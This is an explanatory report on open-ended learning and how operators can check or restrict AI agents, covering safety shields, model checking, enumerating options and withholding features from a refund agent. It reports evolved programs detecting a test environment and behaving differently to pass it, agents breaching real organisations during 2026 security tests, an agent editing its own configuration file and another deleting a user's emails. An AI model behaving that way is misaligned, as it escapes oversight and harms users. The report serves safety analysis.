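Here η is the strength of the reward for accepted discoveries, and λ is the strength of an anchor that pulls the system back towards its original range of outputs. With η = 1 and no anchor, *d* rises by 1 each round. After ten rounds, the system is about 22,000 times more likely to repeat the old discovery than to make the new one, and may never make the new one. With λ = 1, that ratio never exceeds about 2.7. The repeated mazes in the version of SPADE without outside documents look like a practical case of lost coverage. But an anchor can only preserve what the system could already produce, so extending that range takes something else, such as mutation or human guidance.

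Feedback can fail even if the checker's error rate stays the same, because new discoveries become rarer. Suppose half of every 10,000 candidates are invalid and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of those, or 50. Early on, when 2,000 of the candidates are new and valid, 50 errors do little harm. Once only 20 are new and valid, the system adds more errors than discoveries to its store and then trains on both.

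Even a loop that avoids both failures slows down. Under one common assumption about how quickly new discoveries become rarer, the work needed to make *D* discoveries grows in proportion to *D*<sup>α</sup>, where α is greater than 1. If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as much work.

### A world bigger than the learner

Another group of researchers expects the environment's size to keep an agent learning. The "big world hypothesis" is that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the best possible strategy (notice of a talk by Khurram Javed from Amii, a Canadian AI institute, 2023). One reason, given in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), is that an agent is part of its environment, so a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator*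 (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a small agent has to choose what to take in, keep and discard.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turn this into a goal for an agent, which they call interactivity:

Interactivity = *K*(future) − *K*(future | past)

*K*(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's next stretch of behaviour, and *K*(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the record of its past behaviour. Random behaviour scores about zero because the past doesn't help to predict it. Constant behaviour also scores about zero because it is already simple. Behaviour must be complex but follow from what came before to score high.

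Interactivity is generally impossible to compute, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate it by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. They prove that if an agent of any size stops learning, it does worse at this approximate goal than it could have.

The proof shows that the agent has a reason to keep learning, but not that it will succeed. Lewandowski and colleagues tested agents that observed only their own actions. Standard nonlinear deep networks soon failed to produce behaviour with any predictable structure. Simpler deep linear networks continued to produce it, and did better with more layers. Their actions followed a wave that kept changing shape. This is continual adaptation, but few people would call it discovery. The exact measure can also reward repetition, because an agent that replayed an irregular 1,000-bit pattern would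 score about 1,000 bits each time.

A big world has the same weakness as the unbounded ground around Lehman and Stanley's maze. It guarantees there is more to learn, but not that an agent will make progress by learning it. An agent with too little memory might spend its whole life relearning things it had discarded.

### New concepts and new tests

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, accept the goal of open-ended AI but argue that current systems lack two abilities it requires. Systems rarely invent concepts and keep them for later use, which Cao and Yang call the vocabulary gap. Systems also can't judge whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value will appear only later, which they call the verifier gap. The value of "entropy", for example, became clear through theories and technologies that didn't exist when physicists introduced the concept.

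Cao and Yang require a new concept to reduce the total description length across a family of tasks, even after counting the description of the concept itself. It must also let the system solve some tasks that it couldn't previously solve within its search budget.

Suppose an agent on the block floor has ten building plans of 50 instructions each. It defines "arch" in 30 instructions, which shortens each plan to 25. The total, including the definition, falls from 500 to 280, so the concept passes the first test. If the agent can search only for plans of up to 60 instructions, it can't find a plan for a bridge that takes 120. If "arch" shortens the bridge plan to 40, the agent can find it, and the concept passes the second test too. Cao and Yang assign an infinite length to any task the system can't solve, so the saving would be infinite as soon as the agent could build the bridge. The first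 test therefore makes sense only for tasks that were already solvable.

The search budget also narrows their disagreement with Momennejad and Raileanu. The agent could always have written the bridge in basic instructions, and "arch" only helps the agent find it within the budget. Combining old parts may therefore be enough in principle, but a system with limited time still needs new concepts.

Cao and Yang place systems on four levels:

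| Level | What the system can change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its answer | Ordinary language-model assistants |
| L1 | Its answer, repeatedly, using feedback from a fixed test | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Some of its concepts or research plans, within a task and test that people supply | DreamCoder, AI co-scientists |
| L3 | Its concepts and its standards for judging them | None, as of July 2026 |

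DreamCoder shows that machines can already invent concepts in a narrow setting. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into reusable functions, and uses them to solve later tasks. Cao and Yang left the top level empty based on their judgement of published systems, not on an experiment. For example, they assert that a current system with no training in mathematics would not invent the concept of number, but they did not test one.

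*Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) describes a partial answer to the verifier gap. One agent looks for cases that the current solution gets wrong, and another must then solve both the new cases and all the earlier ones. The test grows as the system improves, but the range of possible cases and the standard for a correct answer stay fixed.

### The plateau that Hughes and colleagues expected

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues predicted that models would soon plateau if they were improved only by scaling up training on passive data. Two years later, Cao and Yang described recent progress in scientific and mathematical discovery as rapid. That progress doesn't refute the prediction, because the systems behind it did not rely on passive data alone. Avestimehr and colleagues say that the loop of generating, checking and retraining is becoming the dominant approach to discovery with AI. A direct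 test would require training a model only on passive data, with as much computation as the leading systems use.

In SPADE, a small-scale study, the largest model gained nearly three times as much from reinforcement learning in environments that it kept generating as from the hand-built set, so most of the improvement depended on environments that changed along with the model. These are the developers' own figures for one model, and they can't be extended to the largest commercial systems.

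Mathematics provides evidence about the fourth step. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by generating formal proofs and checking them in Lean. Olympiad problems already have known solutions, so this is evidence of skill rather than of new knowledge. FunSearch found results in pure mathematics that no human had found, using a language model to write and revise programs and keeping those that scored well. People had supplied both the problem and the test. Discovery of this kind requires generating and testing, as Hughes and colleagues say, but it does not require the ability to invent new standards.

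A mathematical claim deserves more weight when outsiders can check it. Anyone can rerun a formal proof or a program without trusting the company that produced it, though they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A proof in ordinary prose remains the developer's claim until independent mathematicians have read it, which could take years for a large batch of proofs.

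### Open-ended training and open-ended deployment

When Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended, the artifacts they mean are the successive strategies it produced during training. For AdA, they mean the saved versions of the agent. In both cases, novelty is a property of the series. Someone can copy one version, stop training it and deploy it without continuing the series. So even if only an open-ended process can produce a superhuman system, the deployed system may not have to be open-ended.

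Some AI systems can keep learning after training stops. AdA, for example, can use its memory of earlier trials to work out a strategy for a new task without any change to its network. To stop a deployed system from finding new strategies, an operator would have to limit its memory and surroundings as well as freeze its network.

The distinction works best for fixed services, such as transcribing speech, playing Go or controlling a familiar machine. Users want the same task done well every time and have little use for novelty. If the big world hypothesis is right, a frozen system will fall behind as conditions change. Its developer can then train and test a new version before replacing the old one, so the learning still happens outside deployment.

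Withholding these features mostly fails for research agents, because finding what nobody knew when their training ended requires them to try ideas, observe the results and build on them while in use. People can still use a program that FunSearch found without running FunSearch, so an operator can confine the agent and release only results that have passed a check. However, the agent's environment remains open-ended, and the check has to become stricter as genuine discoveries become rarer.

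A general assistant that writes code, browses the web and remembers past work can provide a fixed service, such as filling in a form, or do research, such as finding a better algorithm when a user asks for one.

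## When an environment's options can be listed

Whether an operator can list an assistant's options depends on what counts as an option. It could be a complete strategy, a step-by-step sequence of actions, or a reachable outcome, meaning a situation the assistant's actions can bring about. These lists can differ enormously in length, and a safety check rarely needs all of them.

### Four buttons and ten steps

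An agent that presses one of four buttons at each of ten steps has 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible action sequences, which a computer can list almost instantly. If the buttons move a robot one square north, south, east or west across a large open floor, the sequences end on 121 different squares, so an inspector who cares only about where the robot finishes can list those squares instead.

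Now suppose a light turns red or green after each press. A strategy has to specify a button for every series of lights the agent might have seen. There is one such series before the first press (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third, and 512 before the tenth. These add up to 1,023 situations with four choices in each, so there are 4<sup>1,023</sup> strategies, or about 10<sup>616</sup>.

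An inspector could instead list complete histories, which record every press and the light that followed it. Each step can go eight ways, so there are 8<sup>10</sup> histories.

| Steps | Action sequences | Strategies | Complete histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 16,384 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | About 10<sup>616</sup> | 1,073,741,824 |

A computer that checks a million histories per second would finish the ten-step list in about 18 minutes. The agent's ten steps will match one of these histories whatever strategy it follows, even if the strategy is random or still being learned. If none of the histories is harmful, no strategy can do harm in ten steps, so the inspector doesn't need to list the strategies.

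The histories must include everything that matters to the inspector. If pressing a button is dangerous only when someone is standing in the robot's way, the inspector also has to record whether someone is there at each step. Adding one yes-or-no fact per step makes the ten-step list 1,024 times longer.

### One text field

The buttons could be replaced with a single text field, where the agent can send one message of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup> possible messages, or about 10<sup>470</sup>.

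No computer will ever go through all the possible messages. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, put the number of particles in the universe at about 10<sup>80</sup>, its age at about 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, and the shortest meaningful time at about 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds. Even if every particle had checked one message in every such instant since the universe began, together they would have checked only about 10<sup>140</sup>.

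The number of messages is still finite, so the log |*A*| cap in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* applies, at about 1,082 nats. An environment can therefore fail that paper's test of open-endedness and still have more options than anyone can list.

The outcomes can sometimes be listed even when an environment has a text field. If the program that receives the message looks only for the words "north", "south", "east" and "west", and rejects everything else, the 10<sup>470</sup> messages have five possible effects. The outcomes can't be listed when the receiver can respond differently to almost any difference in wording, as a person or a program that runs the message as code can.

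### What solved games show

Games with exact rules show how far a computer can get with a long but finite list. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved by computer that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, and the project had begun in 1989. Researchers distinguish three levels of solution:

| Level | What researchers know | Example |
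|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play | Hex on large boards |
| Weak | The result, and a strategy that achieves it from the start | Checkers |
| Strong | The result from every position that can arise | Awari |

Schaeffer and colleagues worked from both ends of the game. One program calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, producing a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the opening to positions in the database, which took roughly 10<sup>14</sup> computations. The database positions and search computations together number less than a millionth of the possible positions.

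The proof could skip so many positions because it only had to show that one strategy never loses. The program needs just one good move in each position for the side using that strategy, but it must consider every reply the opponent could make. A ten-move game with four options at each move has 1,048,576 lines of play. If the players alternate, checking one side's strategy means following only 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, of those lines.

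The result holds against any opponent, including one that invents strategies nobody has seen, but it covers only a player who follows the proven strategy. An operator could in principle prove something similar about an AI system with a frozen strategy. If the system keeps learning, that proof no longer applies, but a check of every possible history still would, because it doesn't depend on the system's strategy.

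Strongly solving checkers would take a table with 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which Schaeffer and colleagues considered impractical in 2007 even with excellent compression. They estimated that chess has between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> positions. Chess is finite, but it isn't enumerable, because nobody has the resources to go through all its positions. More games can become enumerable as computers improve. The database of checkers positions with up to eight pieces took seven years to calculate, from 1989 to 1996, but only a month to recalculate in 2001.

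Schaeffer and colleagues also guarded against programming and transmission errors. They argued that a single wrong position 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. A safety check has less room for error, because wrongly marking one dangerous state as safe may be enough to cause an accident.

### Checking every state without naming the strategies

Nobody could list all the strategies for tic-tac-toe, but only 5,478 positions can arise. Someone who wants to know whether a particular position is possible can search the positions and ignore the strategies. Model checking applies this idea to hardware and software. In its simplest form, a program takes four steps:

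1. Start with the states the system could begin in.
2. Add every state that any possible action or event could produce from them.
3. Repeat until no new states appear.
4. Look for a state that breaks the rule.

On the five-by-five block floor, a state consists of where the blocks are, where the agent is, and whether it is carrying a block, so there are at most 373,750 states. If the rule is that no block may stand on the square in front of the fire exit, the check fails because the agent can put one there.

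The operator can then add a runtime shield, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and stops any that would break the rule. With the exit clear at the start and the shield in place, the agent can reach at most 10,626 of the 12,650 layouts, and the exit is clear in all of them. The agent may learn any strategy within those limits.

Sometimes the operator doesn't need to list the states either. If a rule holds at the start, and no permitted action can lead from a state that obeys it to one that breaks it, the rule will always hold. This is true even on a floor with no edges and an endless supply of blocks. The agent could keep making new layouts forever, and nobody could list them all, but if the exit starts clear and no permitted action can block it, the operator can still guarantee that it will stay clear.

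A shield often has to act well before the harm would occur. For example, suppose a robot is moving along a track that ends in a drop. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one, or keep it the same, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. It is travelling at speed 3 with six free squares ahead.

| Next speed | Free squares left afterwards | Squares needed to stop | Shield's decision |
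|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 (3 + 2 + 1) | Block |
| 3 | 3 | 3 (2 + 1) | Allow |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Allow |

At speed 4 the robot would still be on the track after its next move, but no later action could prevent an accident. A program can find such states by working backwards from the accidents, much as Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game. It marks every state from which no action reliably avoids both accidents and states already marked, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked state.

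### Where no accurate model exists

These guarantees apply only to a model of the environment. If the track is wet and the robot needs one more square to stop than the model assumes, the robot falls even though the calculation is correct. The block floor's shield could fail in a similar way. Suppose it checks only the square where the agent puts an object down, and the agent learns to glue two blocks together. The agent could then put one end of the pair down on a neighbouring square and leave the other end in front of the exit.

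A model must include every event that could happen and would break the rule. It can include events that never happen, but the shield will then block more than it needs to. The shield also needs accurate information about the environment's state and control over every route by which the agent can act. Someone has to define the harm exactly, which is easy when the harm is a block on a particular square but hard when it is a misleading answer to a customer.

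When the whole environment is software, its code can serve as the model, though the designers may not know everything the code permits, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment showed. An assistant that browses the web has no such model, because its operator doesn't have the code of the websites it visits and nobody has an accurate model of the people who will read its messages.

The operator can still verify some rules about what leaves the system. If the only mail program available to the assistant refuses every address outside the company, the assistant can't email an outsider directly, whatever strategy it uses. The operator can verify this without a theory of human behaviour, but the guarantee doesn't cover what a colleague might do after reading a message from the assistant, such as forwarding it.

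### Permitted conditions in automated driving

Engineers who build automated vehicles can't model everything that happens on a public road either. Their established practice is to state the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, called its operational design domain. The term appears in J3016, SAE International's standard on levels of driving automation. The conditions can cover weather, location, time of day and type of road. An operator might allow a shuttle to run only on certain mapped streets, in daylight, without snow and below 40 kilometres per hour. If the conditions no longer hold, a human driver takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation.

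The domain lists conditions, not strategies or outcomes. Ten conditions with five settings each would give 9,765,625 combinations. A computer can immediately check whether the current combination is on the permitted list, but nobody could road-test a vehicle in all of them.

Unlisted situations can still arise under permitted conditions, which is a known weakness of this practice. On a mapped street on a clear day, a mattress can fall off a lorry, or a bystander can start directing traffic around an accident. The vehicle is still inside its domain, so the rule about leaving the domain doesn't apply. Engineers can add mattresses to their tests, but that doesn't prepare the vehicle for other unlisted situations. A general response such as stopping works in many more situations, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous.

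An operational design domain also doesn't remove all the features that produce new strategies. It can keep a vehicle away from snow, but people on the permitted streets still learn how the vehicle behaves. If pedestrians find that it always gives way, they may start stepping out in front of it, and its developers will need a new response.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors argue that nobody can list everything an object might be used for, even in principle. In physics, they say, researchers can state the possibilities in advance. Before anyone hits a billiard ball, for example, the edges of the table already limit where it can go.

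Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that biology doesn't allow this, because evolution keeps finding new functions for existing parts. Water got into the lungs of some lungfish, and a sac that held both air and water could evolve into a swim bladder, which controls a fish's buoyancy. A worm or a bacterium could then evolve to live only in swim bladders. They argue that nobody could name all the changes of this kind that might happen to humans in the next three million years, because nobody could name every environment that might favour such a change, or know when the list was complete.

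Kauffman and Roli apply the argument to a screwdriver. A person can use one to open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window, or can tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. They call the number of uses indefinite, because it is no particular finite number and nobody can show that it is infinite. The uses also have no order, and nobody can deduce one use from another. For instance, someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't deduce from this that its corners can crack coconuts. Kauffman and Roli conclude that the uses don't form a mathematical set, because nobody could prove that two collections of uses had the same members.

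Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend this to AI. They say an algorithm needs a predefined stock of objects and properties, which it can only combine or make deductions from. They compare its world to a supply of LEGO bricks, whose shapes allow a vast but fixed set of combinations. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can put the bricks together in ways their shapes don't allow. Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms can't discover truly new uses, and that a purely algorithmic system can't achieve artificial general intelligence or truly open-ended evolution.

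*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) claims that no algorithm can find all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, find a new one. The first claim is more convincing than the second, which doesn't follow from it. No program can list every true statement of arithmetic, but programs have proved statements that nobody had proved before.

Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But the program would still have to get those facts somehow. A robot might discover by accident that the block is hard and sharp, but they say it wouldn't know that this mattered. If success took several such discoveries, the robot would have no sign of progress until the last one.

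Novelty search was one response to this difficulty. Agents have sometimes overcome it, as the seekers did in hide-and-seek when they learned to surf on boxes.

Roli and colleagues would not count this as a new use, because they hold that digital organisms in Avida exploit only what the simulation's premises already implied. By that standard, nothing a program does inside a simulation could count against their conclusion. The distinction also makes little difference to an inspector, because a use that nobody noticed is still missing from the list, even if it was implicit in the code.

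Researchers now test language models on this kind of improvisation. *CreativityBench* (2026) includes a prompt for listing six uses of one part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and the situations in which each would fail. The prompt supplies the part's properties and excludes very rare uses. A good answer would therefore show skill at improvising, but not whether a program can find a use nobody had thought of.

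*Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible* criticises Kauffman's wider theory for relying on assumptions it doesn't defend, including that wholes can cause changes in their parts and that unrealised possibilities are in some sense real. But the paper grants Kauffman's premises for the sake of argument, so it doesn't challenge the claim that uses are impossible to list.

The same problem arises in economics. Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, point out that standard models of rational choice assume a complete list of possible states. They instead model people inside an open-ended system, whose beliefs about it can never fully match the truth and who can knowingly continue to disagree. If that applies to safety work, two careful inspectors might produce different hazard lists and have no complete list to check them against.

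### When software fixes the uses

A software interface can avoid the screwdriver problem. A screwdriver is hard, thin and conductive whether or not its maker intended those properties, and each allows further uses. A function that reserves a train seat might take only a seat number and change only one record. An inspector can read the code, list the permitted calls and check what each one changes. Roli and colleagues themselves say that a purely digital environment is completely defined in advance and contains nothing else for an agent to discover.

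This reply works only if the agent can affect nothing beyond the interface. Other customers see which seats are free, so an agent could reserve seats to keep them from a competitor's customers and cancel just before departure. The inspector's list would include every call but might not include this use of them. The agent could also use its choices as a code. With four buttons, ten presses can send any one of 1,048,576 prearranged messages to someone who can see the presses.

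New uses can also appear when the world around an interface changes. Kauffman and Roli note that nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265. Similarly, if another company starts setting its prices by the number of free seats, a reservation becomes a way to influence those prices, even though the reservation system's code hasn't changed.

An operator can reduce these possibilities by giving the agent fewer choices that outsiders can see. If customers choose their own seats and the agent can only accept or refuse each request immediately, each decision conveys at most one bit of information. The agent can no longer reserve seats on its own initiative, although it could still favour some customers over others.

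## What happens when the features are withheld

An operator who takes choices away from an agent expects it to find fewer strategies. Biologists can test this expectation on bacteria, because they control almost everything about the flask the bacteria live in and many generations pass in a week.

### Still and shaken flasks

Rainey and Travisano (1998), in *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, started populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from identical cells. They grew one set in still flasks of broth and the other in shaken flasks. In a still flask, cells at the surface get more oxygen than cells further down, so the flask contains several different habitats. Shaking mixes the broth and removes these differences.

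Within three days, the still flasks contained three main types of bacteria, which the researchers told apart by their colonies on a plate. The original "smooth" type lived in the broth. A "wrinkly spreader" formed a mat across the surface, and a "fuzzy spreader" seemed to live at the bottom. The shaken flasks contained only the smooth type.

Rainey and Travisano tested whether varied populations would stay varied without the different places to live. They used each of ten populations that had diversified for a week to start one still flask and one shaken flask. Over the next two weeks, the still populations stayed varied while the shaken ones quickly lost variety. The variety came back when the researchers stopped shaking the flasks.

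Competition helped to maintain the variety of types. In five of six pairings, a type that started about a hundred times rarer than its rival increased relative to it. Cells in the surface mat, for example, get plenty of oxygen, but the mat grows too heavy and sinks when too many cells join it.

A later review, *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, cites three more studies in which bacteria needed still flasks to diversify. This is good evidence that removing one feature can stop a population from dividing into new types. Evolution may still have continued, because the counts would have missed any mutation that didn't change how a colony looked.

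### An unused food in Lenski's flasks

In a much longer experiment, shaking did not prevent lasting variety. Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* in February 1988. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, and every 75 days they freeze what remains as a record (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*).

Lenski kept the environment simple. The flasks shake constantly, and the small supply of glucose limits growth. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, explain that scarce glucose keeps the populations sparse. This makes it less likely that one strain will come to live on what another releases.

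The bacteria still created opportunities for one another. *E. coli* strains with large and small colonies coexisted for thousands of generations, according to *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* found that the advantage of helpful mutations from early in the experiment usually depended on how common they were. Shaking removes separate habitats, but not the bacteria's effects on each other. Lenski's experiment also used a different species and ran for far longer than Rainey and Travisano's, so the comparison can't show why variety lasted in one and not the other.

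Besides glucose, Lenski's medium contained about twelve times as much citrate, a possible food that *E. coli* can't normally eat when oxygen is present. Leon and colleagues trace the high citrate level to a 1950 recipe, in which the extra citrate made a test involving penicillin more reliable. Later laboratories kept using the recipe, although most of them didn't need so much citrate.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one population had begun to eat citrate. The first cells that could do so appeared after about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, and their descendants had taken over by generation 33,000. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that they reached about four times the ancestor's density, and that one strain later evolved to feed on another's products. After 30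 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to eat citrate.

The ancestor already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying error put a second copy of the gene next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on in oxygen. At first the cells could use only a little of the citrate, because they had to export another useful substance for each molecule they took in. A later mutation let them recover that substance and use all of the citrate.

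To find out why this took so long, Leon and colleagues inserted the switched-on gene into older strains and made them compete with otherwise identical strains that lacked it. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, although the evidence for any advantage was weak. It harmed 11 of 23 later strains, five of which lost more than 20% of their fitness. When it finally arose on its own in the population, it gave an advantage of about 2%. Leon and colleagues conclude that mutations with larger benefits outcompeted it early on, and that some of those mutations then made it harmful. It could succeed only after further mutations had restored its benefit and competition from other mutations had eased.

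An inspector listing the foods available to *E. coli* in 1988 would have had good reason to leave out citrate. The list would have become wrong 15 years later, when the bacteria began to feed on citrate, although nobody had changed what was in the flasks. A safety test that ended after ten years would also have missed this change.

Lenski could have left the citrate out at the start. Removing it later would have harmed even populations that never ate it. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found that three such populations had come to need citrate to grow at their best on glucose, because it helps cells obtain iron. Similarly, an operator should remove unneeded files, permissions and tools before an agent starts work, because other parts of the system may come to depend on them.

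### Faults that became strategies

Simulated environments also contain leftovers and mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from researchers whose programs did something unexpected.

Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for a cable that stops aircraft as they land. Controllers scored better the less force they put on the aircraft and pilot. The process produced controllers that applied a force too large for the simulator to store. The stored value overflowed to zero, so a landing that would have wrecked a real aircraft received a perfect score.

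Another account comes from a university course in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on a board without edges. One evolved program won by making moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include these moves, ran out of memory and crashed. The moves were legal, so a list of permitted moves would have included them.

Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, tried to stop its self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they coped with mutations. He measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then rose, because programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria then made those inputs as varied as the ones in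 the main environment. Programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance.

Researchers told these stories because they were surprising, so the stories are not evidence of how often such things happen. They do show that a restriction is part of the environment and that a learner can adapt to it. Seekers in simulated hide-and-seek adapted too, finding a new use for ramps after the hiders had locked them.

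Learners can also get out of the test environment. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations' systems, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

### Withholding each feature from a working agent

Suppose a railway wants an AI agent to handle refund claims for late trains. The agent's network is frozen, so it doesn't learn through further training. The table shows how the railway could withhold each of the five features that help new strategies appear.

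| Feature | How to withhold it | What this rules out | How it can return | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room for new forms | Offer a fixed menu of actions | Actions that nobody has reviewed | A free text field, or a fault in the software behind the menu | Answers written for their case |
| Opportunities created by inhabitants | Reset the workspace and the agent's memory after each claim | Building on earlier work | Records, emails and notes outside the reset | Long projects and remembered preferences |
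| New tasks matched to ability | Accept only a fixed list of tasks | Practice on steadily harder problems | Users who divide a large task into permitted ones | Help with unusual requests |
| Knowledge from outside | Allow no network access and no new tools | Facts and methods that appeared after training | Documents from users, and software updates | Up-to-date answers |
| Other learners | Allow no contact with other learning agents | Arms races between programs | People who adapt to the agent | Negotiation and teamwork between agents |

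**Room for new forms.** The railway could limit the agent to approving a claim, refusing it or passing it to a member of staff, with one of 20 prewritten explanations attached. That makes 60 possible replies, which an inspector could read in an afternoon. If the agent can write its own explanations, nobody can check every possible reply.

The menu limits the agent only if the software behind it works as the inspector believes. It also makes the service worse for anyone whose claim is unusual. A passenger who missed a train that left on time because the station lift was broken may find that none of the 20 explanations fits.

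**Opportunities created by inhabitants.** In the Chromaria experiment, creatures stopped spreading into new places when other creatures' bodies no longer provided those places. A reset withholds such opportunities from an agent by clearing away whatever it has made.

Lenski's daily transfer shows why an incomplete reset isn't enough. Every morning, the laboratory moved 1% of the bacteria into fresh medium, and these kept their mutations. If the laboratory had instead restarted each flask every day from the frozen ancestor, a lineage would have had only about seven generations to change. In repeat experiments that Leon and colleagues describe, citrate use never evolved in strains from before generation 20,000.

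The railway would therefore have to clear the agent's notes and settings as well as its files. Sheth and colleagues relay a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Restoring the original file every morning would have removed each addition within a day.

A reset can also erase something the operator wanted to keep. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails did so after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. The railway should keep such rules in software that the agent can't change, rather than in the agent's memory.

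Information can also survive in places the railway doesn't reset. The agent may find yesterday's decisions in the claims database, or a customer may paste an old reply into a new claim.

**New tasks matched to ability.** POET's walkers learned to cross difficult terrain by training on a series of other terrains. An agent with a frozen network and no lasting memory can't carry lessons from one claim to the next, so it wouldn't learn much from a series of harder claims. It could still use skills it acquired in training.

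A fixed list of tasks mostly limits what people can ask for, and they can often get around it. A coding assistant that accepts only single functions will still help build a whole program if a user submits the functions one at a time. The user supplies the plan and the memory that the assistant lacks.

An agent without network access keeps what it learned in training but can't look up later events. If the refund rules change and nobody tells the agent, it will apply the old rules to every claim.

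New tools can expand an agent's options faster than anyone can review them. Sheth and colleagues describe ClawHub, a community registry of "skills" that let OpenClaw agents do more. Citing a post from the security company Kaspersky, they say OpenClaw passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch while the registry grew to more than 5,400 skills. If the registry started empty, it gained an average of at least 90 skills a day. They also say an audit found 512 security vulnerabilities.

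These figures show how quickly an inventory can go out of date. They aren't evidence that OpenClaw is open-ended, because many of the skills may do nearly the same thing and a vulnerability is not a new strategy. Reviewing the skills one by one would also miss their combinations, since 5,400 skills form more than 14 million pairs. A single skill can restore another feature that an operator has withheld. Sheth and colleagues report that some skills let an agent change its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

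The railway can avoid this by approving ten tools and blocking the rest. That leaves only 45 pairs to check, but the agent can't use a better tool until someone has reviewed it.

The railway can keep other AI agents away from its own, but it can't stop customers from learning. If some of them discover that a particular wording gets claims approved, they may share it, and the agent will soon receive thousands of claims that use it. The railway still pays for the new strategy, even though customers developed it rather than the agent.

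Freezing the agent makes this worse, because customers keep the advantage until the railway has trained and tested a replacement.

A single customer can bring back four of the five features by remembering earlier replies, inventing tasks, supplying documents and adapting to the agent's decisions. The fixed menu is the only restriction that doesn't depend on how customers behave, so it is the strongest single restriction, as long as the software has no faults and an inspector has considered what the permitted actions can do together.

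With all five restrictions in place, the agent would be little more than an online form that can read ordinary language. That may be enough for a refund service, but the same restrictions would make a research assistant useless.

### Exploring without trying everything

Many uses fall between these two, and their operators need an agent that finds some new strategies but no harmful ones. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how a search could find good solutions without ever testing a catastrophic one. They suggest a simple benchmark where novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a robot that crashes into a wall.

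Novelty search normally requires running a robot to see what it does. Avoiding every crash would require predicting the result beforehand, and the predictions are likely to be worst for the behaviours that differ most from those already observed. Robots can crash safely in simulation, but the simulator has to be accurate. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to arise when agents trained in simulation meet conditions that the simulator didn't reproduce.

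Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a search to an economic regulator, because the designer sets the incentives and surroundings but doesn't specify the products. Biology offers encouraging and discouraging examples. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. One difference is that the breeders chose which foxes would reproduce in every generation, while nobody could control the toads after their release. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations for reconciling control with creativity.

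Sheth and colleagues suggest two kinds of limit. Constrained exploration keeps a system close to behaviours already known to be safe. A complexity budget limits how much each new artifact can differ from the last or how quickly the artifacts change.

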